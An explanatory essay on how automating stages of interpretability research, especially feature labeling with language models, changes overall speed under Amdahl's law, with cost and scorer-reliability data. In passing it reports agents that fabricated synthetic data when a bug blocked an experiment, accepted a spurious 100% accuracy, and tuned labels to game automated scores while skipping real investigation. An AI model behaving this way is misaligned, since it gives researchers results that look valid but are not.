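# How automating one stage of interpretability research shifts the bottleneck

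## The stages of an interpretability project

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure sets, not a programmer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns, so someone has to examine the trained model to find out.

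Researchers did much of the early inspection by hand, examining a network's units one by one and reporting, for example, that one tracked quotation marks and another tracked line length. Language models now do much of this inspection and write much of the supporting code. Whole projects may not speed up as much, because they also have parts that the models barely touch.

### One small project

Suppose a researcher suspects that Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has an internal signal for recorded evidence, such as security footage used to prove a point. As the model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which make up the model's internal activity. A *feature* is a direction or unit in that activity that should ideally correspond to one recognizable concept. Because a single unit often responds to several unrelated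 things, the researcher uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to split the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This SAE has about 16,000 features for one layer.

Next, code runs a large body of text through the model and records where each feature is active. Several features are active on passages about footage. For each of these candidates, a person or a language model reads the passages and writes a *feature label*, a short description of what the feature responds to or does. One candidate gets the label "video".

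To test the label "video", the researcher writes sentences about music videos. The feature doesn't activate on them, so "video" is wrong and "recorded evidence" fits better. The model, the SAE and the music-video test come from real work by Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the fall 2025 cohort of the SPAR research program, who built an AI agent that labels features and tests its own labels in this way.

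The researcher next tests whether the feature affects what the model writes. *Ablation* means switching the feature off while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. *Steering* means turning the feature up or down while the model generates text. Strongly amplifying an evidence feature, for example, should push a story toward tapes and proof. Steering too strongly turns the output into gibberish, so Parkhamchuk and Payne's steering tool searches for a usable strength. A more ambitious researcher might also trace which parts of the model feed into the feature and which parts use it, to map a *circuit*, a set of connected features or components that together carry out a task. Finally, the researcher writes up the findings that passed these tests.

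### Five stages

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis choice | Earlier papers, odd observations, hunches | A claim about the model that a test could refute |
| Experiment code | The claim, a model, an SAE, a body of text | Records of feature activity, candidate features, working tools for ablation and steering |
| Feature labeling | Passages on which a candidate is active | A label for each candidate |
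| Verification | Labels and findings | A judgment on which of them are true |
| Write-up | The findings that held, with their evidence | A paper or post that others can check and use |

People still do most of the **hypothesis choice**. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, observes in *How I Think About My Research Process* that researchers often start without knowing the right question, and he devotes a whole phase of a project to quick exploratory experiments that might suggest one. *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own practice, reports that models propose surprisingly good follow-up experiments once they have a first result to work from. A bad choice at this stage can waste the work that follows, because the code can run, the labels can be accurate and the tests can pass even when the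 question wasn't worth asking.

**Experiment code** is the stage where agents do the most. Writing research and infrastructure code is by far their largest use at OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power. Goodfire gave its agent a model of DNA sequences, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. Among those the agent returned was a feature for ribosomal RNA that Goodfire's researchers had already published. That is one encouraging result from a test run, and agents are less reliable on average. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four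 hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involve launching one. None of these figures is specific to interpretability.

Coding mistakes can pass through later stages unnoticed. If the code matches each record of activity to the token next to the correct one, the labeler will describe the wrong words, and a test built on the same records won't reveal the error. Goodfire has also seen agents generate synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment, and accept a "miraculous" 100% accuracy that came from an error.

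Language models write most labels in **feature labeling** because SAEs can yield hundreds of thousands of features per layer. Delphi, a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI, shows a language model passages that activate a feature and asks it to describe the pattern. A scorer, also a language model, then tries to predict from the label alone which sentences or words will activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use one agent to propose competing labels and test them on targeted prompts, and another to search for candidate features. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of 50 Delphi labels inadequate. One label tied a feature to the preposition "on", but the feature responded to words about television. A researcher who searches the labels for "television" will miss that feature and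 may conclude that the model has no television feature.

**Verification** is split among automated scorers, agents that review other agents' experiments, and people. Interpretability researchers can use ablation and steering to test their claims, an advantage over fields where nobody can intervene on what they study. But Goodfire finds that research has no equivalent of the test suites that agents use to check whether their code works, and someone has to decide when an experiment is complete and whether a result is too good to be true. Mistakes at this stage can put a false finding in the paper, or make the researcher redo work needlessly because a badly designed test rejected a true one.

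In the **write-up** stage, models draft the text and people decide what to claim. Nanda credits Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author of his post, which it drafted using a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens of his earlier writing. Agents also do relatively well at this kind of task inside OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69% for communication, compared with 43% for building research infrastructure. An overstated claim in a paper does its damage when another team bases a hypothesis on it.

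### Going back

Researchers don't go through these stages once, in order. After the music-video test failed, the researcher had to return to the hypothesis, and a revised hypothesis may need new code and new labels. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. The resulting report, *Automation of AI R&D*, describes the work as recursive. A bug or a strange result in the middle of one experiment starts a smaller cycle of guessing and testing within the larger one. Nanda adds that writing up a project exposes missing experiments, and sometimes the researcher has to return to testing or even to exploration.

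Agents also loop, but not always usefully. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories about one feature in five rounds, then rephrased the feature's label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% better score without investigating further.

Any estimate of time saved has to account for the loops, because the time a stage takes is its total over all the passes. A faster stage saves time on each pass, but it may also change the number of passes. When another round of labels takes almost no time, researchers will probably run more rounds, and somebody has to read the results of each one.

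### Hours, days, dollars and results

People conflate four quantities when they talk about "faster research." Human hours are the time people spend working on the project. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the first idea to the finished result, including nights, queues for computers and waits for colleagues. Cost is the money spent on wages and computing. Output is the number of finished results per month, which is usually what outsiders want to know.

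Human hours, elapsed time and the number of finished results can change independently. If a person needs six minutes to label each of 200 candidate features, labeling them all takes 20 hours. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or $78 to $340 for all 200. Using it would save the 20 hours, minus the time spent checking its labels. Elapsed time may not fall at all if the labels wait a week for someone to check them. The number of finished results rises only if the researcher uses the saved hours to finish something.

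Company figures need sorting in the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, which is a measure of money. Its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to Free Press Journal, but agent hours are not one of the four measures. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Such a session can take all day but few human hours, because the person it depends on is busy with something else.

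How large a stage looks also depends on the quantity measured. Training an SAE overnight might take half an hour of a person's attention and twelve hours of calendar time. A formula for overall speedup, such as Amdahl's law, needs each stage's share of project time before automation, and using shares of human hours gives only the speedup in human hours.

### Where the time goes

Owen's interviews are the obvious source for those shares, and they provide a good list of tasks in six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Designing experiments includes writing a first working version, making it efficient, and debugging. Most of these tasks fit the five stages fairly well, though analyzing results belongs partly to verification and partly to forming the next hypothesis. The list has no equivalent of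 feature labeling.

The interviews don't provide measured hours. Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, though Owen infers from their descriptions that these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one guessed that debugging took about 70% of coding time. One participant estimated that an agent that could run well-defined experiments would save 60% of their time, while another estimated "hours or days in a multi-month project". These estimates vary widely for people in the same broad profession, and interpretability was only one of several specialties among the participants. Owen calls the estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests measuring time use by screen recording.

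METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has since done this for software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) labeled recordings of work on 74 programming tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and spent time reviewing AI output, writing prompts and waiting. The developers were maintaining software, though, not testing whether a claim was true.

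Two studies come closer to research. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down the time a researcher spent on one project about exam questions, about 80 hours over ten days, in which agents produced all the content. Framing the problem took 10% of the researcher's time, evaluation design and statistics took 15%, and building and running the pipeline took 52.5%. These figures are approximate and come from a single project. They also don't show what share of the time each stage took before agents were available, because the project already used them. *Dr. Claw* (2026) includes a condition without AI, for seven doctoral students in other areas of AI, and times ideation, experiment and publication separately. But the students reported their times without AI from memory, while software logged their times with the study's tool. The times for the experiment stage also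 leave out the hours when models were running.

There appears to be no measured time budget for interpretability research itself, from 2024 or later. Any figure for the share of a project's time that labeling or coding used to take is therefore a guess, and calculations that depend on such a figure should be repeated with several values.

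## Amdahl's law applied to one faster stage

If a tool speeds up one stage of a project and doesn't change the other four, two numbers determine how much faster the whole project gets. The *time share*, f, is the fraction of total project time the stage took before automation. The *stage speedup*, s, is how many times faster the stage runs after automation.

### Deriving the formula

Call the old project time T. The stage took fT of it, and everything else took (1 − f)T. With the tool, the stage takes fT/s, and everything else takes as long as it did before. The *overall speedup*, S, is the old project time divided by the new one:

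S = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

T cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how long the project is. As s grows, f/s shrinks toward zero and S approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − f). If a stage takes half of the project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed, because the other half remains.

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors that work in parallel. About 40% of executed instructions went to managing data, which he called housekeeping. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors wouldn't shorten it. He thought a specially built machine might cut housekeeping in half but almost certainly not to a third, and he concluded that many processors could reach at most five to seven times the speed of one. The lower figure follows from cutting housekeeping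 in half. If it falls from 40 minutes of a 100-minute job to 20, the job still takes at least 20 minutes, so it can run at most five times as fast.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) writes out the formula by adding up times, much as above, with the number of processors in place of s. In a research project, whatever people still do at the old speed corresponds to housekeeping.

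### A 100-hour example

A hypothetical interpretability project needs 100 human hours. The split of those hours between stages is also hypothetical, since nobody seems to have measured a real one.

| Stage | Before automation | Labeling 100 times faster | Code 5 times faster as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis choice | 15 h (15%) | 15 h (20%) | 15 h (29%) |
| Experiment code | 30 h (30%) | 30 h (40%) | 6 h (12%) |
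| Feature labeling | 25 h (25%) | 0.25 h (0.3%) | 0.25 h (0.5%) |
| Verification | 20 h (20%) | 20 h (27%) | 20 h (39%) |
| Write-up | 10 h (10%) | 10 h (13%) | 10 h (20%) |
| Total | 100 h | 75.25 h | 51.25 h |
| Overall speedup (S) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.95 |

A labeler that works 100 times faster cuts labeling from 25 hours to 15 minutes, but the project still takes 75.25 hours. S is 1.33, about as high as faster labeling can push it. A labeler only ten times faster would give 1.29. Going from 100 to 1,000 times faster would save another 13.5 minutes, so a team that already has a fast labeler has little reason to want a faster one.

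Writing experiment code five times faster saves 24 hours, almost as much as making labeling 100 times faster, because coding originally took longer. With both tools, the project takes 51.25 hours and S is 1.95.

Saving the same number of hours gives a larger speedup when the project is already shorter. If the coding tool had come first, the project would have dropped to 76 hours, and the labeler would then have made it 1.48 times faster instead of 1.33. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from Amdahl's law that each further step of automation yields a greater speedup than the last. This is true if the steps save similar amounts of time, but not in general. Automating the whole write-up next would cut the invented project from 51.25 hours to 41.25, making it only 1.24 times faster.

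For a tenfold speedup, the project has to finish in 10 hours, so the stages that get faster must account for at least 90% of the old time. Exactly 90% is enough only if those stages now take no time. If they run 100 times faster, they must account for about 91%. A team that keeps doing hypothesis choice and verification at the old speed, 35 hours in all, can't speed up the project more than about 2.9 times, however fast the other three stages become. If only verification stays at the old speed, the maximum speedup is fivefold.

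### Adding the cost of checking

So far, the automated labels have needed no more human attention than the old ones did. If they do need more, the extra hours belong in the new project time. Let *added checking*, c, be the new human checking that automation causes, as a fraction of the old project time. Then:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + c)

If the invented project needs ten more hours of checking, c is 0.10. The project then takes 85.25 hours instead of 75.25, and S falls from 1.33 to 1.17.

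Automation breaks even when the added checking takes as much time as the faster labeling saves, or c = f(1 − 1/s). For the 100-times-faster labeler, this is 24.75 hours. With any more checking, the project takes longer than it did when people wrote the labels.

At six minutes per label, the 25 hours of manual labeling would cover 250 features. The break-even point is then just under six minutes of new checking per label. A researcher who spends as long checking each label as they used to spend writing it saves no time, which could easily happen if checking means rereading the same passages. Checking one label in five, at six minutes each, would add only five hours, and S would be 1.25.

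These results depend heavily on the guess that labeling took a quarter of the project. Here is the same calculation for three values of f, with labeling 100 times faster in each case:

| Labeling's share of the old 100 hours | S without added checking | Ceiling | Added checking at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 9.9 h |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 24.75 h |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 49.5 h |

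A team that spent little of its time on labeling can therefore save only a little time with the tool, and it takes less checking to cancel that saving.

Checking can also dominate when a tool does an entire task. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, examines GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes per task without AI. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster, and an expert's review takes 109 minutes. In the formula, f is 1, s is about 90 and c is 109/404, or 0.27. S is then about 3.6, and an instantaneous model would raise it only to 3.7. Both figures assume the best case, in which every draft passes. If experts redo the failed drafts from scratch, S falls to between 1.12 and 1.39, depending on how many attempts the model gets. The times are recorded, but Lijo had to use experts' grading time as a stand-in for review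 time, so 3.6 is approximate.

Human work on an automated stage can include more than checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) lists four kinds: specifying what the AI should do, breaking the task into pieces, verifying the output and correcting mistakes. With a labeler, for example, people could also have to write its instructions and rewrite wrong labels. A fuller formula would have a separate term for each kind of work, and each term would reduce S in the same way as c.

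In Liang's model, all four grow in proportion to the size of the task, so a better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but doubling the task's size still doubles the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is mostly an assumption. It seems reasonable for checks where a person reads every label, but much less so for an automated test that covers 16,000 labels as easily as 200.

S measures only time. If the researcher skips the added checking, c is zero and S goes back up to 1.33, whether or not the labels are true. Lijo illustrates this with two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against its sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and passes it on after six minutes, leaving the wrong figures for someone else to find. Comparisons of S are therefore fair only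 when the finished results are about equally reliable.

### Three meanings of "the bottleneck moves"

When people say that automating one stage moves the bottleneck to another, they may mean that the other stage now takes a larger share of the time, that work is piling up in front of it, or that it takes more hours than it used to. Amdahl's law supports only the first of these claims.

Verification takes 20 hours of the invented project throughout. Its share rises from 20% to 27%, and then to 39%, only because the total falls. Every other stage that doesn't get faster also takes a larger share, including the write-up, which goes from 10% to 20%. After labeling gets faster, experiment code is the largest stage, at 40% of the time. Verification becomes the largest only once code is faster too.

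When a stage takes up a larger share of a project, speeding it up shortens the project by a larger percentage. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, identify a factory's bottleneck by how sensitive the whole line's performance is to the speed of one machine. In a project where stage times add up, that sensitivity equals the stage's current share of the total time. Cutting verification time by 1% would have shortened the original project by 0.2%. It would shorten the version with both tools by 0.39%, about twice as much, even though verification hasn't become any harder.

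Whether work piles up depends on how quickly new work arrives, which isn't in the formula. A researcher who does every stage alone, one project at a time, never has a backlog of other projects. But suppose one person does all of a lab's verification, working 40 hours a week and spending 20 hours on each project. That person can verify two projects a week. If the rest of the lab used to send 1.5 projects a week and now sends three, the backlog grows by one project every week. If the lab still sends 1.5, the backlog doesn't grow, even though verification now takes 39% of the hours in each project.

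*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), discussing AI-assisted hardware design, says that checking work must arrive more slowly than reviewers can do it. Wang calls this a simplification, since real reviewers and jobs differ, but it explains why faster production can overload a review stage that used to keep up. It also suggests limiting incoming work as a remedy. The open-source project Pi does this, according to the programmer Armin Ronacher, by automatically closing proposed code changes unless they come from trusted contributors.

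Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became "a new bottleneck" as the company's engineers began to produce more code, and it describes this kind of overload as a signature of Amdahl's law. The observation may well be accurate, but Amdahl's formula compares two ways of doing the same amount of work. Here the amount of work reaching review had grown, because the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The formula gives review a larger share of the total time when code is written faster, even if the amount of code stays the same, and it can't show whether reviewers will fall behind.

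A backlog doesn't prove that automation caused it, either. *Economic Analysis of Production Bottlenecks* (Lawrence and Buss, 1995) uses a model of production queues to show that bottlenecks are inevitable when jobs arrive at different rates, or when resources differ in processing rate or cost. A lab probably had a slowest stage before it used any language models. To attribute a backlog to automated labeling, someone would have to compare how fast work arrived before and after labeling was automated.

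A separate claim is that verification takes more hours in absolute terms. In the invented project, this would mean an increase from 20 hours to, say, 30. The extended formula can represent the increase with c = 0.10, but c is an input that has to come from observation. c could even be negative if the automated labels were better than the old ones and needed less checking.

### What the argument takes for granted

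The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one of these premises:

1. The workload stays the same. The faster project has as many features to label and findings to test as the old one.
2. The stages happen one after another, so their times add up.
3. Stages can't substitute for each other. More labels, for example, can't make up for less verification.
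4. The stages without a tool stay at human speed.

The first premise is doubtful when a stage takes almost no time. Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law because people who get more processors run larger problems. Similarly, researchers who can get labels almost instantly may label more features. They may also run more rounds of labeling and testing, and the formula omits the extra verification unless it is included in c. The project may then take at least as long as before, though it may answer a bigger question.

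If the third premise fails, Amdahl's law can underestimate the maximum speedup. A researcher might use many quick labels to avoid some slow tests, which would shorten the verification stage even without a new tool for it.

The fourth premise may not last, since AI companies are working on the other stages as well. Amdahl himself conceded that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another in single-processor computers, though nobody could easily foresee how they would overcome the next. Wang's hypothetical hardware project shows how much the limit on overall speedup depends on verification staying slow. The project takes 100 units of time, including 20 to produce the design and 70 to verify it. Producing the design 20 times faster makes the whole project 1.23 times as fast. If engineers can also safely reuse three quarters of the old test evidence, which adds four units of record-keeping,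 the project becomes 3.08 times as fast as it was originally.

### Stages that overlap

The second premise is safe for one person's working hours, because nobody works two hours at once. It often fails for elapsed time.

Suppose two people share the invented project. The first 10 hours of coding produce the records of feature activity. One person can then label features while the other spends the remaining 20 coding hours building tools for ablation and steering. Verification needs both the labels and the tools, and labeling takes longer, at 25 hours, so the project takes 15 + 10 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80 elapsed working hours. These steps form the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. The overlap already saves 20 hours of elapsed time without reducing the total work.

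If labeling becomes 100 times faster, the labels are ready in 15 minutes, but verification has to wait for the tools, and the project takes 15 + 10 + 20 + 20 + 10 = 75 hours. The two people together still save 24.75 hours of work, which again gives an S of 1.33 in human hours. In elapsed time they save five hours, and S is only 1.07. If the tools had taken 25 hours to build, faster labeling wouldn't have finished the project any sooner.

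Building the tools is now on the critical path, so labeling faster won't finish the work sooner. Starting verification earlier might help, because one person can run any tests that need only labels, such as trying a label on new sentences, while the other is still building the tools.

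## What automated feature labeling saves and what it leaves to check

The 100-hour example assumed that a tool could label features 100 times faster than a person. That assumption is easy to defend, since a language model running on a single graphics processor takes about three seconds to write a label and four more to test it on a handful of passages. How much this speed helps a project depends on what the team does with the extra labels and how many of them someone has to check.

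### From activity records to a scored label

The usual method comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. A neuron is a single unit of the network itself, but the same steps work for SAE features.

A program first runs a large body of text through the model and saves passages in which the feature is active. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text to label the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They kept the passages with the strongest activity, which is common practice. However, EleutherAI found that labels based only on the strongest examples were too narrow, and that labels based on examples from the whole range also fit passages where the feature was weakly active. Parkhamchuk and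 Payne report that more than 98% of activations lie below the top range and look much noisier than those within it.

Next, a language model reads some of these passages, with the active words marked, and writes a label. One feature in EleutherAI's examples is active on "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", so "idioms" would be a sensible label. The model can also write several candidate labels. Choi and colleagues generated 25 at a time and kept the highest-scoring one.

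An automated scorer then tests the label on passages that the labeler hasn't seen. In *simulation*, the method Bills and colleagues used, the scorer uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In *detection*, the scorer predicts only whether a whole passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, the scorer gets a passage with some words marked and predicts whether those are the words that activate the feature. For detection, EleutherAI tested each feature on 50 passages from across its range of activity and 20 random passages on which it was inactive.

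### What a label costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. The estimated cost per feature fell from about 13 cents to about 0.1 cents with Llama or 0.6 cents with Claude.

Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. At Claude's prices, writing a million labels cost $3,400. Testing each label on five passages cost $96,000 by simulation, but only $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. Checking the labels was the pipeline's bottleneck, and EleutherAI avoided it by giving the scorer an easier task. The new scores only partly agree with the simulation scores, with a correlation of 0.61.

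The low estimate also seems to include very little testing. At the same prices, writing 1.5 million labels and testing each on five passages would cost $8,910, slightly more than the $8,500 total. Testing each label on 70 passages would cost about $53,000, not including the cost of writing the labels.

Later labels have cost more because the methods do more work for each one. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 on 458,752 neurons, or 4.6 cents each. For each neuron, they generated and scored 25 candidate labels for its positive activity and 25 for its negative activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost far more, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. MAIA, an agent for vision models, falls in the same range. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid $65 to label 100 neurons with it in one model and $116 in another.

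For comparison, the human expert in Choi and colleagues' study took six hours to label 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes each. At the $70 an hour that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid their experts in *DECODE*, each label would cost $4.20. The last column below shows the cost of labeling an SAE with 131,072 features at each price.

| Labeler | Cost per label | Cost of 131,072 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Methods before mid-2024, as EleutherAI estimated | $0.13 | $17,500 |
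| EleutherAI, with Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $114 |
| EleutherAI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.006 | $743 |
| Choi and colleagues, best of many candidates | $0.046 | $6,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne, agent that tests its labels | $0.39–$1.70 | $51,000–$223,000 |
| Human expert at $70 an hour | $4.20 | $550,000 |

These prices are for different models in different years, so they don't form a single trend, but the cost of "automated labeling" varies more than a thousandfold among them. A human label costs less than three times as much as one from an agent at $1.70.

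It isn't clear what benefit the more expensive labels provide. On 27 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent averaged 81.6% across three automated scores, while the simpler Delphi averaged 83.8%. The agent may not label features very well, or the scores may not measure what it does well.

### A saving on work that nobody would have done

According to Kim and colleagues, SAE studies typically inspect around a hundred features by hand. At 3.6 minutes each, labeling that many would take about six hours, so a team that would otherwise have stopped at a hundred saves six hours, however many labels the tool produces. Labeling 1.5 million features by hand would take 90,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work, but that doesn't count as time saved because nobody was going to do it.

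Gustafson's alternative to Amdahl's law, *scaled speedup*, starts from the project as it is after automation and asks how long the same work would have taken without the tool. Let f′ be labeling's share of the new project time, and count that time as 1. Everything else takes 1 − f′, and would have taken just as long before. Labeling takes f′, and would have taken s times as long by hand. So:

Scaled speedup = (1 − f′) + f′s

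Suppose automated labeling takes five hours of a new 100-hour project and runs 1,000 times faster than a person. Then f′ is 0.05, and the scaled speedup is 0.95 + 50, or about 51. The team has done 5,095 hours' worth of work in 100 hours. But labeling accounts for 5,000 of those hours, or about 50,000 labels at six minutes each by hand, and the other 95 hours of work went no faster than before.

Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of 51 for this project, because labeling would have taken 98% of the time if people had done all the work by hand. The speedup in the 100-hour example was only 1.33 because labeling took 25% of that project's time. The right number depends on what the team would have done without the tool. If the team would have labeled 250 features, the speedup is 1.33, and the other 49,750 labels are extra output that may or may not be useful.

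With a label for every neuron, people can search a whole model by meaning, which they can't do with a hand-labeled sample. Choi and colleagues built an interface for this and found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible. They report that users have traced known failures of the model to such misleading associations. A team labeling a hundred neurons by hand probably wouldn't have known to choose these.

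Labels also tend to get worse as the work expands, but Gustafson's formula counts them all equally. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) labeled features from two SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 features and the other with about 65,000. The larger SAE's labels fit worse on all four of their measures, perhaps because finer features are harder to put into words. Scores also drop sharply as the model under study grows, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a Bau Lab course page that covers Bills and colleagues' work. A team that uses automated labeling to take on bigger models and SAEs should therefore expect a larger share of bad labels.

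### What automated scorers test and miss

A label predicts where a feature will be active, and the prediction can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers all of the feature's activity, so it has high *recall*. But it also predicts activity wherever else "stop" appears, so it has low *precision*. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the activity after "won't".

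Simulation, detection and fuzzing all favor labels that are too broad. If a feature fires on only some uses of "stop", the label "the word stop" is too broad, but random passages seldom contain the word and so rarely expose the error. Human raters who see only the strongest examples will miss it too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that rating labels against only those examples, perhaps the most common test, measures only recall. A harder test is to have a model write new passages from the label and see whether they activate the feature. When EleutherAI tried this, the passages failed to activate the feature for a significant fraction of labels, though this may partly reflect how well the model wrote them.

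Other features are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One feature in EleutherAI's tests was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, with no visible pattern, but it made the model more likely to write words such as "her", "she" and "herself" next. The right label is "promotes gendered pronouns", which can't be confirmed by testing where the feature is active. Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of the features they examined in this group, and every automated method they tried mislabeled them. A person correctly described one such feature as anticipating a word related to applications, but that label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a steering tool for finding such effects but rarely used it, because the results didn't improve its score.

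Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels using both the text that activates a feature and the output it promotes. Puri and colleagues credit this combination with more accurate labels and better results on tests of cause and effect. In their own comparison, labels based only on the words a feature promotes were the best at predicting its effect on output but the worst at describing what activates it.

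Their evaluation tool, FADE, measures both sides by giving each label four scores between 0 and 1. The averages below are for their own labels on the SAE with about 16,000 features.

| Score | What the test asks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do passages written from the label activate the feature more than random text does? | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | In real text, do passages containing the concept activate the feature more than others do? | 0.78 |
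| Purity | Is the feature's strong activity limited to the concept? | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | Does steering the feature make the concept appear more often in the output? | 0.17 |

Clarity measures how often a passage written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random passage does. It is zero if this happens in half of the pairs compared, and 0.57 if it happens in 78.5% of them. Faithfulness measures how much steering the feature can increase a concept's frequency in the outputs, as a share of the largest possible increase. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature switched off and in 25% at the best steering strength, the increase is 15 points out of a possible 90, for a score of 0.17. Ordinary neurons averaged only about 0.01. Some of these low scores may be due to a limitation of the test, which can't detect when a feature suppresses a concept.

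The same label often scores well on one measure and poorly on another. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because passages about belts in general don't activate the feature. Choosing labels by a single score can therefore make them worse in other ways. Puri and colleagues found that the 10% of Choi and colleagues' labels with the best simulation scores were barely better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

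Labeling methods also get tuned to the scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script, which tried several strategies and kept whichever label scored best, beat both Delphi and their agent. They concluded that everything they tried drifted toward gaming the scores. Labels by human experts averaged 67.6%. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and that label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The experts were aiming for accuracy and tried to cover edge cases. When Choi and colleagues let their expert see the scores and revise, the gap was much smaller, 0.55 against 0.61 for the automated labels. So a human label may score low only because the person wasn't writing for the scorer.

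Even a justified low score can come from either a bad label or a feature that is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores based on labels don't separate the two. If a feature responds to many unrelated things, no short label will score well, and rewriting the label wastes the researcher's time. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's test, the best score by any method fell from 91.6% for features dominated by one word to 76.7% for the most diffuse ones.

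### What human checking adds, and its price

A thorough human test of a single label can cost far more than writing it. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to know how well labels for vision neurons matched the neurons' activity on all images, not only those that activated them most strongly. To test one label, three people would each have to judge whether the labeled concept appears in each of about 50,000 images. At 0.4 cents per answer, that comes to about $600.

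A small random sample of images doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare and the sample may contain no examples. Rater mistakes make this worse, since raters were wrong 13% of the time even on clear concepts such as lizards. If 50 of the 50,000 images showed a lizard, a rater with that error rate would pick out about 44 of them, but would also report lizards in nearly 6,500 images that have none.

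The remedy was to use a cheap image model to select the most informative images, correct the statistics for that selection, and combine several people's answers with the image model's own estimate. *Beyond Top Activations*, the revised version of the study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that this reaches the same accuracy with about 13 times fewer images and three times fewer ratings per image, about a 40-fold reduction in all. The first version claimed a 150-fold reduction. In that version, the team spent 72 cents per label, about what it cost to have MAIA write one, to get two ratings on each of 90 images, and expected the final correlation to be off by 12% to 16%.

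The ratings covered 1,000 labels from five methods. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons' activity, and MAIA's had 0.12. The same method had also scored highest in the automated evaluation, which suggests that automated scores are more trustworthy for comparing labeling methods than for approving particular labels. However, the study used image models and non-expert raters, and it tested only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does.

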